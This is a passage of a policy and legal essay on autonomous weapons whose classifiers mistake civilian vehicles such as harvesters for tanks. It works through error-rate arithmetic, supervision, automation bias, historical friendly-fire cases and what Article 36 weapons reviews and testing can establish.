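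The ICRC considers all the measures necessary but has pointed out that they set no maximum area or duration. A state could confine its weapon to a thousand square kilometres of farmland for the whole of August and still say it had limited both.

### The same weapon in two places

Suppose a system accepts 95% of real targets and 50% of unfamiliar objects. It looks once at every object in an area and engages each one it accepts. In an area with 90 targets and 10 unfamiliar objects, it engages an average of 85.5 targets and 5 unfamiliar objects, so about 6% of its engagements are wrong. In an area with 10 targets and 90 unfamiliar objects, the same system engages an average of 9.5 targets and 45 unfamiliar objects, so about 83% are wrong.

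The table adds a system that accepts only 5% of unfamiliar objects.

| False acceptance rate | Wrong engagements with 90 targets and 10 unfamiliar objects | Wrong engagements with 10 targets and 90 unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 83% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 32% |

An estimate that the classifier accepts 50% of unfamiliar objects is too high for objects that look nothing like a target, but about right for lookalikes. EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, accepted between 1% and 65% of unfamiliar images, depending on the image collection.

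The number of wrong engagements for each correct one is

(false acceptance rate ÷ 95%) × (unfamiliar objects ÷ targets)

The last term rises from 1/9 in the first area to 9 in the second, a factor of 81. To keep wrong engagements at 6%, developers would have to cut the false acceptance rate by the same factor, from 50% to about 0.6%. Wang and colleagues achieved 0.4% on radar images, but their rate rose to 8% when the viewing angle changed. At that rate, about 43% of engagements in the second area would be wrong.

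Near a town there may be hundreds of cars, vans and tractors for every tank, far more than nine unfamiliar objects for each target. With 10 tanks and 1,000 such vehicles, even the system with a 5% false acceptance rate would be wrong in 84% of its engagements. Most cars look much less like tanks than a harvester does, so the real false acceptance rate should be lower here, but it would have to be very low to make wrong engagements rare.

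### Limits on area, time and number of strikes

Shrinking the area reduces the number of wrong strikes but not their share if the mix of objects stays the same. In half of the second area, with 5 targets and 45 unfamiliar objects, there would be half as many wrong strikes, but they would still be 83% of the total. A boundary helps much more if it separates targets from unfamiliar objects. Suppose 8 of the 10 tanks are in a wood with only 2 unfamiliar vehicles. If the commander confines the weapon to the wood, the share of wrong strikes falls to about 12%, even with a false acceptance rate of 50%.

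To draw that boundary, the commander has to know roughly where the tanks and the farm machines are, perhaps from a drone flight that morning. But the better this information is, the less reason the commander has to let a weapon search for its own targets. Autonomy is most useful when the commander knows what is in the area but not exactly where, for example because the tanks keep moving inside the wood.

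A time limit helps because such information goes out of date. The mix of vehicles may also change during the day. If only 5 of the 90 farm machines are out after dark, about 21% of the engagements at night would be wrong, compared with 83% in daylight. Harvest crews often work late when the weather is good, so somebody would have to check how many machines are still out.

A cap on the number of engagements limits the total damage but leaves the share of mistakes unchanged. With a cap of five in the second area, the expected number of wrong strikes falls from 45 to about 4. Norway wanted a cap after which someone has to reauthorize the weapon, and called this a very practical way to keep its results in line with the commander's intent. This could be more useful than the calculation suggests, because the person can see what the weapon has hit. If the cap is one, there is an 83% chance that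 the first strike will hit a farm machine, and the person will presumably refuse to reauthorize the weapon. However, the weapon has to send back a usable picture, and the refusal would come too late to protect the driver of that first machine.

Any of these limits can fail if the commander doesn't know which sensor the weapon will use. Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the GGE's characterization covers networks in which one sensor captures the data, another component validates it and a third carries out the strike, and that these roles may change with the circumstances. A false acceptance rate measured with one camera may not hold if another camera takes over during the mission.

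### Restricting the targets

The ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature limits what a commander may attack, but it does not change what the sensor mistakes for those objectives. Even if all the targets in the calculation were tanks, which are military by nature, 83% of the engagements in the second area would still be wrong.

The restriction deals with a different risk, that an object's legal status changes before the strike, as with the requisitioned bus.

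The restriction also rules out some target profiles that many civilian vehicles would match. Without it, a commander could add a profile for a model of civilian pickup that enemy soldiers have taken over, and the weapon would then accept every pickup of that model. The restriction does not change the risk of confusion for the targets that remain. Few civilian objects behave like an incoming missile, but a tracked machine with a long pipe could still be mistaken for a tank.

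Even missiles can be confused with something else, as the crew of a British aircraft found in 2003.

### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like Patriot's own. Such a missile is among the clearest examples of a military objective by nature.

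Patriot's classifier used fixed rules about how an object flies, not rules learned from examples, but its fault was similar to that of a neural network failing on an unfamiliar object. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, found that the rules were very broad because they had to cover the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world. The Tornado's flight path met these rules. In Scheirer and colleagues' terms, the region labelled "missile" contained a lot of open space.

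A human crew decided to fire, with about a minute to make the decision. They queried the aircraft's transponder, a radio device that answers a coded signal, and received no reply. The inquiry found that the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also lacked the information about the wider airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft returning. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

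The crew believed a missile was coming at them, and nearly everything they knew about it came from the system that had made the mistake, so it would be unfair to blame everything on excessive trust.

Friendly flights also far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles during the main campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If the batteries had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a threat, they would have fired at about four friendly aircraft. They shot down two, the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 whose pilot also died.

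### How long a supervisor has

At the GGE's final session, Singapore objected to Ireland's proposal that people must retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It argued that in air defence, incoming threats may arrive in seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully, and that constant human control contradicts the idea of autonomy.

Norway supported similar wording but did not read it as requiring constant control. It wanted people to be able to apply any judgement the law requires of them to the weapon, including when circumstances change after activation. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. If the duty is only one of care, a diligent commander has met it, whatever the weapon could do afterwards.

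Under Pakistan's distinction, the Patriot crew had the capacity to wait but little information on which to base that decision. A commander who sends a weapon over farmland with no radio link may have taken great care beforehand, but has no capacity to stop it. Singapore's objection is convincing for missiles, but a tank or a harvester in a field will usually still be there a minute or two later.

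### Why supervisors agree with the software

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other information or one's own judgement contradicts it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The participants had to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice that the researchers attributed to a human analyst or an AI system.

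People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Trust also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could leave operators more trusting than no course would. This is only a possibility, because the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives were at stake.

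*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested something closer to a decision to kill. Participants in a simulation saw a rapid series of images, decided whether one of them had shown an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire on it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision. The advice lowered the share of correct answers from about 70% to about half, which is no better than guessing.

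That result is alarming, but the images went by so fast that people had good reason to doubt their own memories. An operator who can keep looking at the vehicle relies less on memory. A supervisor should probably identify the object before seeing the software's label, although this takes longer and defeats some of the purpose of having the software.

### How people compare with the software

A supervisor can correct the software's mistakes only by correctly identifying what it got wrong. The best-known military comparison of people and software involves Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects such as tanks about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. For some objects, Maven's rate could fall below 30% in snow or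 other difficult conditions.

The 84% figure is not especially reassuring, even though these numbers are nearly three years old and image recognition has improved a great deal since then. The numbers don't include a false acceptance rate, so a missed tank and a tractor labelled as a tank could both count as errors, though only the second puts a civilian in danger.

A civilian study suggests that people's accuracy holds up better than a model's on new pictures. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues trained five people to use all 1,000 ImageNet categories and tested them on the original collection and on a newer one assembled in the same way. The best models of 2020 matched the best person overall, but every model did worse on the new pictures than on the old, while the people did equally well on both. People also know about things that aren't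 on a model's list of categories, so someone who has never studied farm machinery may still doubt that a harvester is a tank.

This advantage shrinks when someone else supplies the label. The workers who built ImageNet mostly looked at pictures that a web search had returned for a category and confirmed whether each one belonged, much as an operator confirms a marked target. They accepted the Denison barb and the other unfamiliar objects in Fi-ImageNet-1k this way. The workers were not trained analysts and had little reason to examine each picture closely, but unfamiliar objects that resemble a known category tend to fool both people and software.

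People can also misread a machine's correct output. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

Adding a person doesn't always improve the result. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone was better. A supervisor should therefore help most with unfamiliar objects, as long as people remain better at recognizing them. On familiar tanks in clear weather, a good classifier may soon do better without a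 supervisor, if it doesn't already.

A supervisor can greatly reduce the share of strikes that are wrong, but can bring it down to a tolerable level much more easily if the classifier is already good. Suppose a supervisor reviews everything that the system with a 50% false acceptance rate accepts in the area with 10 targets and 90 unfamiliar objects. The supervisor stops 80% of the wrong engagements and mistakenly stops 5% of the right ones. About nine strikes on targets and nine on other objects go ahead, so half of the strikes are wrong, down from 83%. With a false acceptance rate of 5%, the same supervisor would reduce the share from 32% to 9%. But if automation bias means that the supervisor stops only 30% of the wrong engagements, 78% of the first system's strikes would still be wrong.

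### Which objects reach a person

Reviewing every accepted object takes a lot of attention, so designers may prefer to have a person review only the objects the software rejects. The US directive's rule that a weapon must stop or seek operator input is similar. Whether this approach protects civilians depends on the rejection threshold.

In the invented test with 20 known military vehicles and 10 unfamiliar objects, a threshold of 75% rejected one military vehicle and six unfamiliar objects. If the weapon passes these seven to a person, the person may recognize the military vehicle it missed. But the weapon would have held fire on all seven anyway, so the review doesn't prevent any of the four wrong strikes on the unfamiliar objects the weapon accepted. The review could also add a wrong strike if the person mistakes a rejected excavator for a rocket launcher and approves an attack on it.

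Having a person review the objects the system rejects helps civilians when it allows a stricter threshold. At a threshold of 97%, the system in the same test accepted none of the unfamiliar objects but rejected half of the military vehicles, which few armed forces would tolerate. A reviewer can approve most of those vehicles as targets, but must examine 20 objects to do so, and civilians lose the benefit if the reviewer also approves many of the 10 unfamiliar ones.

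The person also needs time, a working link and, preferably, information that the classifier didn't have, such as a view from another angle or a report that the farm is still operating. A person who has only the same grainy picture and the label "possible tank" is in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

A high rejection rate can suggest that an area contains many unfamiliar objects. A system that accepts 95% of targets should reject about 5 objects in 100 if the area contains only targets. With a false acceptance rate of 50%, it would reject about 45 in 100 in the area where 90 of 100 objects are unfamiliar. That figure would give a commander good reason to suspend the mission, because the system is probably also accepting unfamiliar objects as targets there. Snow could also cause many rejections, but that would be a good reason to pause too.

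An alarm of this kind can protect a harvester without anyone examining it individually. The alarm is least effective with a classifier that accepts nearly every unfamiliar object, because there will be few rejections to notice. If there is only one harvester and it scores as high as the clearest tank, the weapon will neither reject it nor refer it to a person, however strict the threshold.

Only someone who also looks at the accepted objects can catch that mistake. If the weapon has to wait for this person's approval, it is no longer autonomous under the usual definition. If the person has only a veto, the weapon strikes unless someone notices the harvester and reacts in time. A veto also needs a radio link. If an enemy jams the link, the weapon strikes whatever it accepts, unless its designers have made it hold fire when the link is lost.

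## What a weapons review can establish about unfamiliar objects

The weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I gives the people who approve a weapon for service a chance to find its faults, with much more time than a supervisor with a veto has. Reviewers can find out how the weapon responds to harvesters by showing it some, but finding out how it responds to machines that nobody thought to test is much harder.

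### When a state must review a weapon

The duty begins when a state starts studying a weapon and covers any weapon that is new to that state, so a government that buys an old drone from a neighbour still has to review it. In the standard guidance, *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006), the ICRC advises governments to start the review as early as possible and to reach their own conclusion, whatever the seller tells them. A government buying the tank classifier may struggle to reach its own conclusion, because often only the seller knows what was in the training data.

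Article 36 requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use "in some or all circumstances." If the law would prohibit it in all circumstances, as with a poison gas shell, the state has to give the weapon up. If the law would prohibit it only in some, the state can approve the weapon with conditions. A reviewer might approve the tank classifier for open desert but not for farmland during the harvest. The result also depends on which treaties the state has joined. A state that joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines has to reject such a mine, but other states may approve it.

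The ICRC's 1987 commentary limits the review to the weapon's normal or expected use, because soldiers can misuse almost anything. Sending a tank-hunting weapon over farmland where there are enemy tanks is an intended use, so a reviewer still has to consider the harvesters it may encounter there.

Each state decides who conducts its reviews. Sweden uses a delegation that includes lawyers, officers, doctors and engineers. In the United Kingdom, military lawyers at the armed forces' doctrine centre conduct the reviews. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but has reviewed its weapons since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. Its reviews are generally done by lawyers in the service that wants the weapon.

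More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but researchers usually count about 20 or fewer that are known to have a standing review procedure. Other states may review weapons without announcing it. No rule requires a state to publish its findings, and most don't, although the ICRC encourages governments to share their procedures. Australia described its procedure to the GGE in 2018. Outsiders can therefore sometimes learn how a state reviews weapons, but rarely what evidence led it to approve one.

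### Weapons law or targeting law

Lawyers disagree about which rules a reviewer should apply. On the narrow view, a review covers only the rules on weapons themselves. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* lists three main questions: whether the weapon is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a banned class. The tank classifier would probably pass all three tests, since a commander could direct it at tanks in an empty desert. The commander would be responsible for everything in Article 57, including target verification, at the time of an attack.

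This division of work suits a rifle, which doesn't verify targets. But in the weapons that Sari (2026) analyses, the software confirms the individual object just before the strike. The commander cannot inspect a neural network in the field, so if the reviewers don't examine how well it confirms targets, probably nobody will.

In *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), the lawyer Damian Copeland supports a wider review. He argues that if a weapon takes over a function regulated by the law of targeting, reviewers should assess that function against that law. The wording of Article 36 supports this view because it covers prohibitions in "this Protocol", which includes Article 57. The ICRC also advises in its guide that reviewers can't assess a weapon in isolation from its expected use.

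Before a war, engineers can measure how often a given classifier, with a given camera and threshold, accepts farm machines as targets. The usual objection that nobody can apply targeting rules in advance is therefore much less convincing about recognition than about proportionality. It is right about proportionality because no reviewer knows how many civilians will be near a particular tank when it is attacked.

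The dispute also affects the verdict more than the evidence needed to reach it. Even a reviewer who takes the narrow view has to decide whether the weapon is indiscriminate, and the ICRC's guide lists the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism among the relevant facts. Both kinds of reviewer therefore need to know how often the weapon will classify a civilian machine as a tank.

### What exactly is under review

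A reviewer also has to decide which components count as part of the weapon. The GGE's characterization, adopted in September 2026, covers weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The Chair said the meaning had not changed, but Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!, doubts this. The older wording excluded a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Sari suggests that the new wording might require states to review equipment that is not itself a weapon simply because it may feed into an autonomous weapon's targeting.

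It is unclear whether the negotiators wanted that. The wider reading has an advantage for unfamiliar objects, because reviewers would have to test every camera that might take over during a mission.

Mitt Regan of Georgetown University thinks the debate has concentrated too much on whether a person is involved in the final moments of targeting. An abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026) describes an AI-enabled weapon as a "sociotechnical system" of people, machines and institutional rules, whose interactions produce the outcome. On this view, the relevant people in the harvester case include whoever chose the training pictures, whoever set the rejection threshold, and whoever wrote the manual, which may or may not mention farm machinery.

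Lawyers can't assess all this without engineers. Alan Backstrom and Ian Henderson argue for collaboration between the two in *New capabilities in warfare* (2012), an article on the legal and engineering issues in Article 36 reviews. Engineers need to know which legal principles will apply to the weapon, and lawyers need to know how soldiers will use it so that they can help write meaningful operating guidelines. Backstrom and Henderson add that secrecy often keeps the two groups apart, even within one government.

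An engineer might report that an open-set classifier has an AUROC of 95%, and a lawyer might take this to mean that the weapon is right 95% of the time. The lawyer needs to ask how many civilian machines, and of which kinds, the weapon accepted as targets in tests at the threshold it will use in service.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers draw 300 unfamiliar vehicles at random, show each to the tank classifier once, and it accepts none. At 95% confidence, the classifier's actual false acceptance rate is then at most about 1%. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 35% after a perfect score on seven MSTAR vehicle types.

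For n independent trials without an error, the general formula is:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a classifier wrongly accepts none of the n unfamiliar vehicles in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large. With 300 vehicles the bound is about 1%, and testers need about 3,000 trials without an error to lower it to 0.1%. If the classifier accepts one vehicle out of 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but the test can't show that it is.

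The formula holds only if the test samples are independent. Suppose the testers have only 20 machines, each of a different category, and take 100 pictures of each. If the classifier accepts none of the 2,000 pictures, the formula gives a bound of 0.15%. That bound would be wrong because pictures of the same machine are not independent samples of unfamiliar objects. MSTAR has the same limitation, since its thousands of images show only a few types of vehicle.

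The testers' effective sample size is 20, the number of categories they tested. A category "fails" if the classifier accepts its pictures more often than an agreed rate. If the 20 categories were drawn at random and none failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of all categories that fail is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%.

| Test with no failures | What the test bounds | 95% upper bound |
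|---|---|---|
| 300 vehicles drawn at random, one picture each | Share of vehicles accepted | 1% |
| 3,000 vehicles drawn at random, one picture each | Share of vehicles accepted | 0.1% |
| 20 categories drawn at random, 100 pictures each | Share of categories that fail | 14% |
| 60 categories drawn at random, 100 pictures each | Share of categories that fail | 5% |
| 300 categories drawn at random, 100 pictures each | Share of categories that fail | 1% |

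If the 100 pictures of a harvester cover many angles and distances, and the classifier wrongly accepts none of them, the test puts an upper bound of about 3% on the false acceptance rate for that harvester. But more pictures can't make up for missing categories. Suppose the classifier always accepts one category in ten and never accepts the others. The chance that 20 randomly drawn categories include none of the ones it accepts is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, however many pictures the testers take of each.

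A developer might reply that this is too pessimistic, because pictures of the same machine differ in light, dust and angle. Statisticians have a standard way to allow for this:

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of pictures, m is the number per category, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a category, from 0 (no more alike than results from different categories) to 1 (identical). With 2,000 pictures, 100 per category, the effective number of pictures is 2,000 if ρ is 0, about 183 if ρ is 0.1, about 40 if ρ is 0.5, and 20 if ρ is 1.

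A test without errors contains no information about ρ, because all the results are the same. Testers could estimate ρ from the test results of earlier versions of the classifier that made mistakes. If nobody kept those results, a careful reviewer should count each category as one trial.

Developers can also get a clean result by testing enough versions of a classifier. If the true failure share is 14%, each version has about a 5% chance of passing a test with 20 categories. With ten versions and independent results, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The real figure will be lower because versions of one classifier resemble each other, but a reviewer should still ask how many versions failed before the one under review.

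A small test is therefore much more useful for showing that a classifier is bad than for confirming that it is good. If a classifier fails on 30% of categories, the chance that it passes on all 20 categories chosen at random is less than one in a thousand.

### Where the test objects come from

The bounds hold only for the population that the testers sampled. If testers use twenty machines from the car park of a test range, the formula still gives 14%, even though those machines are not a random sample of any population relevant to a commander. To draw conclusions about a weapon's use in a given area, testers need to list the categories found there and sample from that list.

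Farm machinery also differs between regions. Small tracked harvesters are common in rice fields, while most large combines on European wheat farms have wheels. A weapon that passed its tests among wheeled combines might do much worse in rice-growing regions. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, suggest that developers ask whether a system designed within one country can legally be deployed in another. For a classifier, part of the answer depends on which vehicles people use in the second country.

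Scenarios could help reviewers specify the area. UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes realistic situations in which armed forces might use autonomous weapons. The institute ran workshops based on them during the GGE's last session, with questions about compliance with the law of war. A reviewer could take such a scenario and also ask which civilian objects would be in the sensor's view.

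Testers can also sample vehicles instead of categories. They might fly the weapon's camera over the area and randomly select 300 of the civilian vehicles it records. Each type of vehicle will then appear about as often as it would during a mission. If the classifier accepts none of them, the test supports the claim that it accepts less than 1% of the civilian vehicles in that area and season, which is close to what a commander needs to know. The sample can include several vehicles of the same category because the claim is about the traffic as a whole.

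This method can miss rare objects. If one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, there is a 74% chance that a random sample of 300 contains none. Testers should therefore add ambulances and other specially protected objects, and report their results separately. They should also add the civilian machines that look most like the target, since lookalikes cause most of the difficulty in image tests. These additions can expose particular faults, but testers must exclude them when calculating the bound.

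No sampling formula applies when an enemy chooses objects to fool the weapon, because the choice is not random. Testers have to attack the classifier themselves and see how long it takes to fool it.

### What a reviewer could ask for

A weapons reviewer who wants to know how a classifier will treat unfamiliar objects could ask for six things:

1. *The list of known categories*, with a description of any other objects that developers used in training. Without it, nobody can tell which test objects are unfamiliar.
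2. *Results on civilian and protected objects that developers held out of training*. People outside the development team should choose these objects and keep them secret until the test.
3. *The false acceptance rate at the threshold the weapon will have in service*, with its upper bound, for each category as well as on average. An average of 2% over 50 categories could mean 2% for each, or 100% for harvesters and zero for the rest.
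4. *What the weapon does when it rejects an object*. It might hold fire, ask an operator, or treat the object as background and attack a tank parked next to it.
5. *The conditions of use*, including the area, season, sensor, viewing angles and expected mix of civilian objects.
6. *The changes that will trigger a new review*, such as retraining, another camera or a different threshold.

For a weapon meant for use near farms, the false acceptance rate is the hardest item to omit from the review file. Article 36 requires a state to "determine" whether a weapon's use would be prohibited, and it is difficult to see how anyone could find this use lawful without some idea of how many farm machines the weapon will attack. For a weapon meant for the open sea, a reviewer might reasonably accept a much shorter file.

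Conn and colleagues propose a similar record for each weapon system. Its eleven headings include intended uses, known and anticipated risks, internal and external components, testing, training and deployment. They borrow the general idea from aviation, where crash investigators look for the point of failure across the aircraft's whole life. Everything in the list above would fit under their headings, but a developer could fill in "testing" and "known risks" without reporting any false acceptance rates.

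### What existing texts already require

Article 36 requires a weapons review but does not specify what evidence it must rely on. The ICRC's guide is advisory, the US directive binds only the Pentagon, and the GGE text is not binding.

The GGE's July 2026 draft, which the ICRC summarized in August, nevertheless called on states to test weapons "in realistic and variable operational environments" and to ensure that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets were adequately predictable and reliable. It also called for traceability and explainability. The ICRC considered these requirements essential to meaningful human control.

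Negotiators were still changing the relevant paragraphs the day before adoption. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the Chair had amended one paragraph to address "concerns over varying national obligations", since Article 36 does not bind every participating state. Another now provided that the weapon could be understood, because it is difficult to ensure that people actually do understand it. Some delegations objected that certain terms had no agreed meaning in the law of war, so the Chair added explanations. Armenia welcomed the fact that the text still included legal reviews and safeguards on reliability and bias.

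The table compares the six items with existing texts. "Draft" refers to the GGE's July 2026 draft unless another date appears.

| Evidence | Nearest existing basis | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Known categories | ICRC guide: a technical description of the weapon | A full list of categories and of other training objects |
| Held-out civilian and protected objects | US directive and draft: realistic testing | Objects whose categories were absent from training |
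| False acceptance rate | ICRC guide: accuracy and reliability of targeting; draft: adequate reliability | A rate at the service threshold, with an upper bound, for each category |
| Action on rejection | US directive: stop or ask when outside set limits | The same rule for unfamiliar objects |
| Conditions of use | Article 36: "some or all circumstances"; ICRC guide: expected use | A list of the civilian objects expected in the area |
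| Triggers for a new review | ICRC guide and US directive: modified weapons; December 2025 draft: modifications with "significant impact" | Naming retraining and threshold changes as triggers |

"Realistic" testing is the entry most open to interpretation. A test with live vehicles, smoke and rain may be very realistic and still include only tanks, rocket launchers and radar vehicles. Such a test could satisfy the wording of the draft without ever showing the classifier an unfamiliar object.

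The December 2025 draft also allowed for "realistic simulations". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE in March 2026, objected to relying on them. The objection is sound for new categories, because a simulated field contains only the machines that somebody decided to model. Simulation is more useful for testing changes in conditions. Once engineers have an accurate model of a harvester, they can cheaply show it to the classifier from a thousand angles, in dust and at dusk.

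### Retraining and the next review

The ICRC advises states to review a weapon again if they modify it after approval. Modifying a missile usually requires designing and buying new hardware, but a file sent overnight may be enough to modify a classifier.

The December 2025 rolling text from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems provided for a review of modifications with a "significant impact" on the targeting functions. Stop Killer Robots objected to the word "significant". By September the Chair was using "material" throughout the revised draft, saying that words like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. An engineer deciding whether a modification needs legal review may not find "material" any clearer.

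The invented test with 20 known military vehicles and 10 unfamiliar objects shows how a developer could get this wrong in good faith. Suppose the developer lowers the rejection threshold from 75% to 60%. The system still accepts 19 of the 20 military vehicles, so anyone who checks only those will conclude that the change had no effect. But the system now accepts six of the 10 unfamiliar objects, up from four.

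The US directive requires regression testing after software changes, which means repeating earlier tests to check that nothing critical has got worse. Repeating those tests protects civilians from the threshold mistake only if they included unfamiliar objects.

Retraining also makes the test harder to repeat. Suppose the classifier fails to reject two of the 20 held-out categories, harvesters and drilling rigs. The developers add pictures of both to the training data, and the new version passes on the remaining 18. Harvesters and drilling rigs can now no longer show how the classifier treats unfamiliar objects. The other 18 are a biased sample, because the old version already rejected them. To repeat the original test, someone has to find new categories each time.

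A review can establish even less about a classifier that keeps learning during a mission, since the version the reviewers tested may no longer exist when the weapon fires. Reviewers could require developers to freeze the software before each mission. Compliance would be easy to check, and a commander would lose little from the rule in a two-hour mission.

A full legal review of every ordinary update would probably be unworkable. A more practical rule would be to repeat the unfamiliar-object test after every change to the network, the threshold or the sensor, and to consult lawyers if the results for any protected category get worse or the upper bound exceeds the figure in the original approval. Adding a new category of target should always require a full legal review, however small the update file.

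### Cost, secrecy and false assurance

The obvious objection to all this is the expense. Conn and colleagues, using facial recognition as an example, accept that more detailed datasets take more time and money, and describe this as a trade-off. Finding 300 categories of civilian vehicle and recording each with a military radar would be a major project, and many states have no review procedure, let alone a test range.

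Each state would pay considerably less if states shared the cost. Tractors and ambulances are not secret, so allies that use the same sensor could build one library of civilian objects and test many weapons on it, as long as developers never train on the part reserved for testing. A small first test can also eliminate the worst classifiers at little cost. Buyers have the most leverage before they sign. A notice from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) for a briefing on military procurement describes this as the phase when states specify requirements for human-machine interaction and conduct legal reviews. A ministry could make the six items a condition of the contract and let manufacturers who want the sale pay for much of the testing.

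Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. An enemy who learned that a classifier rejects harvesters but accepts a certain lorry could disguise tanks as harvesters and use the lorries as decoys. That is a good reason not to publish the results, but reviewers can still see them, since they work for the state that owns the weapon and can have security clearance. A manufacturer may also want to keep its training data from the buyer. A held-out test partly solves this problem, because testers can run it without seeing the training data if they know which categories the data included.

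Conn and colleagues suggest keeping the detailed record for each weapon confidential and maintaining a separate public database of autonomous capabilities and their known risks. The database could list "may accept unfamiliar civilian vehicles as targets" as a risk without revealing any weapon's error rate. Outsiders would still have to trust the state's own figures. Under the December 2025 draft, states would share their practices only within security and commercial limits, and no version of Article 36 that states are likely to accept would fully remove the need for that trust.

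The most worrying objection is that better evidence could make people too confident. A staff officer who reads "less than 1%" two years later may take it as a general guarantee, not remembering that it applied to one camera over one province in winter. Even at that rate, a weapon that encounters 1,000 civilian vehicles could wrongly strike up to ten of them. A commander who would never have used an untested weapon near a town might use a tested one there, and more civilians could die as a result.

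Reviewers should still give the commander the classifier's error rate, but they can make it less dangerous by writing its limits into the approval, so that the figure lapses when the sensor, season or region changes. They can also give a number of machines instead of a percentage, because "up to two of the 200 farm machines in this area" is harder to misread. If nobody has tested the classifier on the machines in the area, the approval should state that the error rate there is unknown and exclude that area until somebody has measured it.
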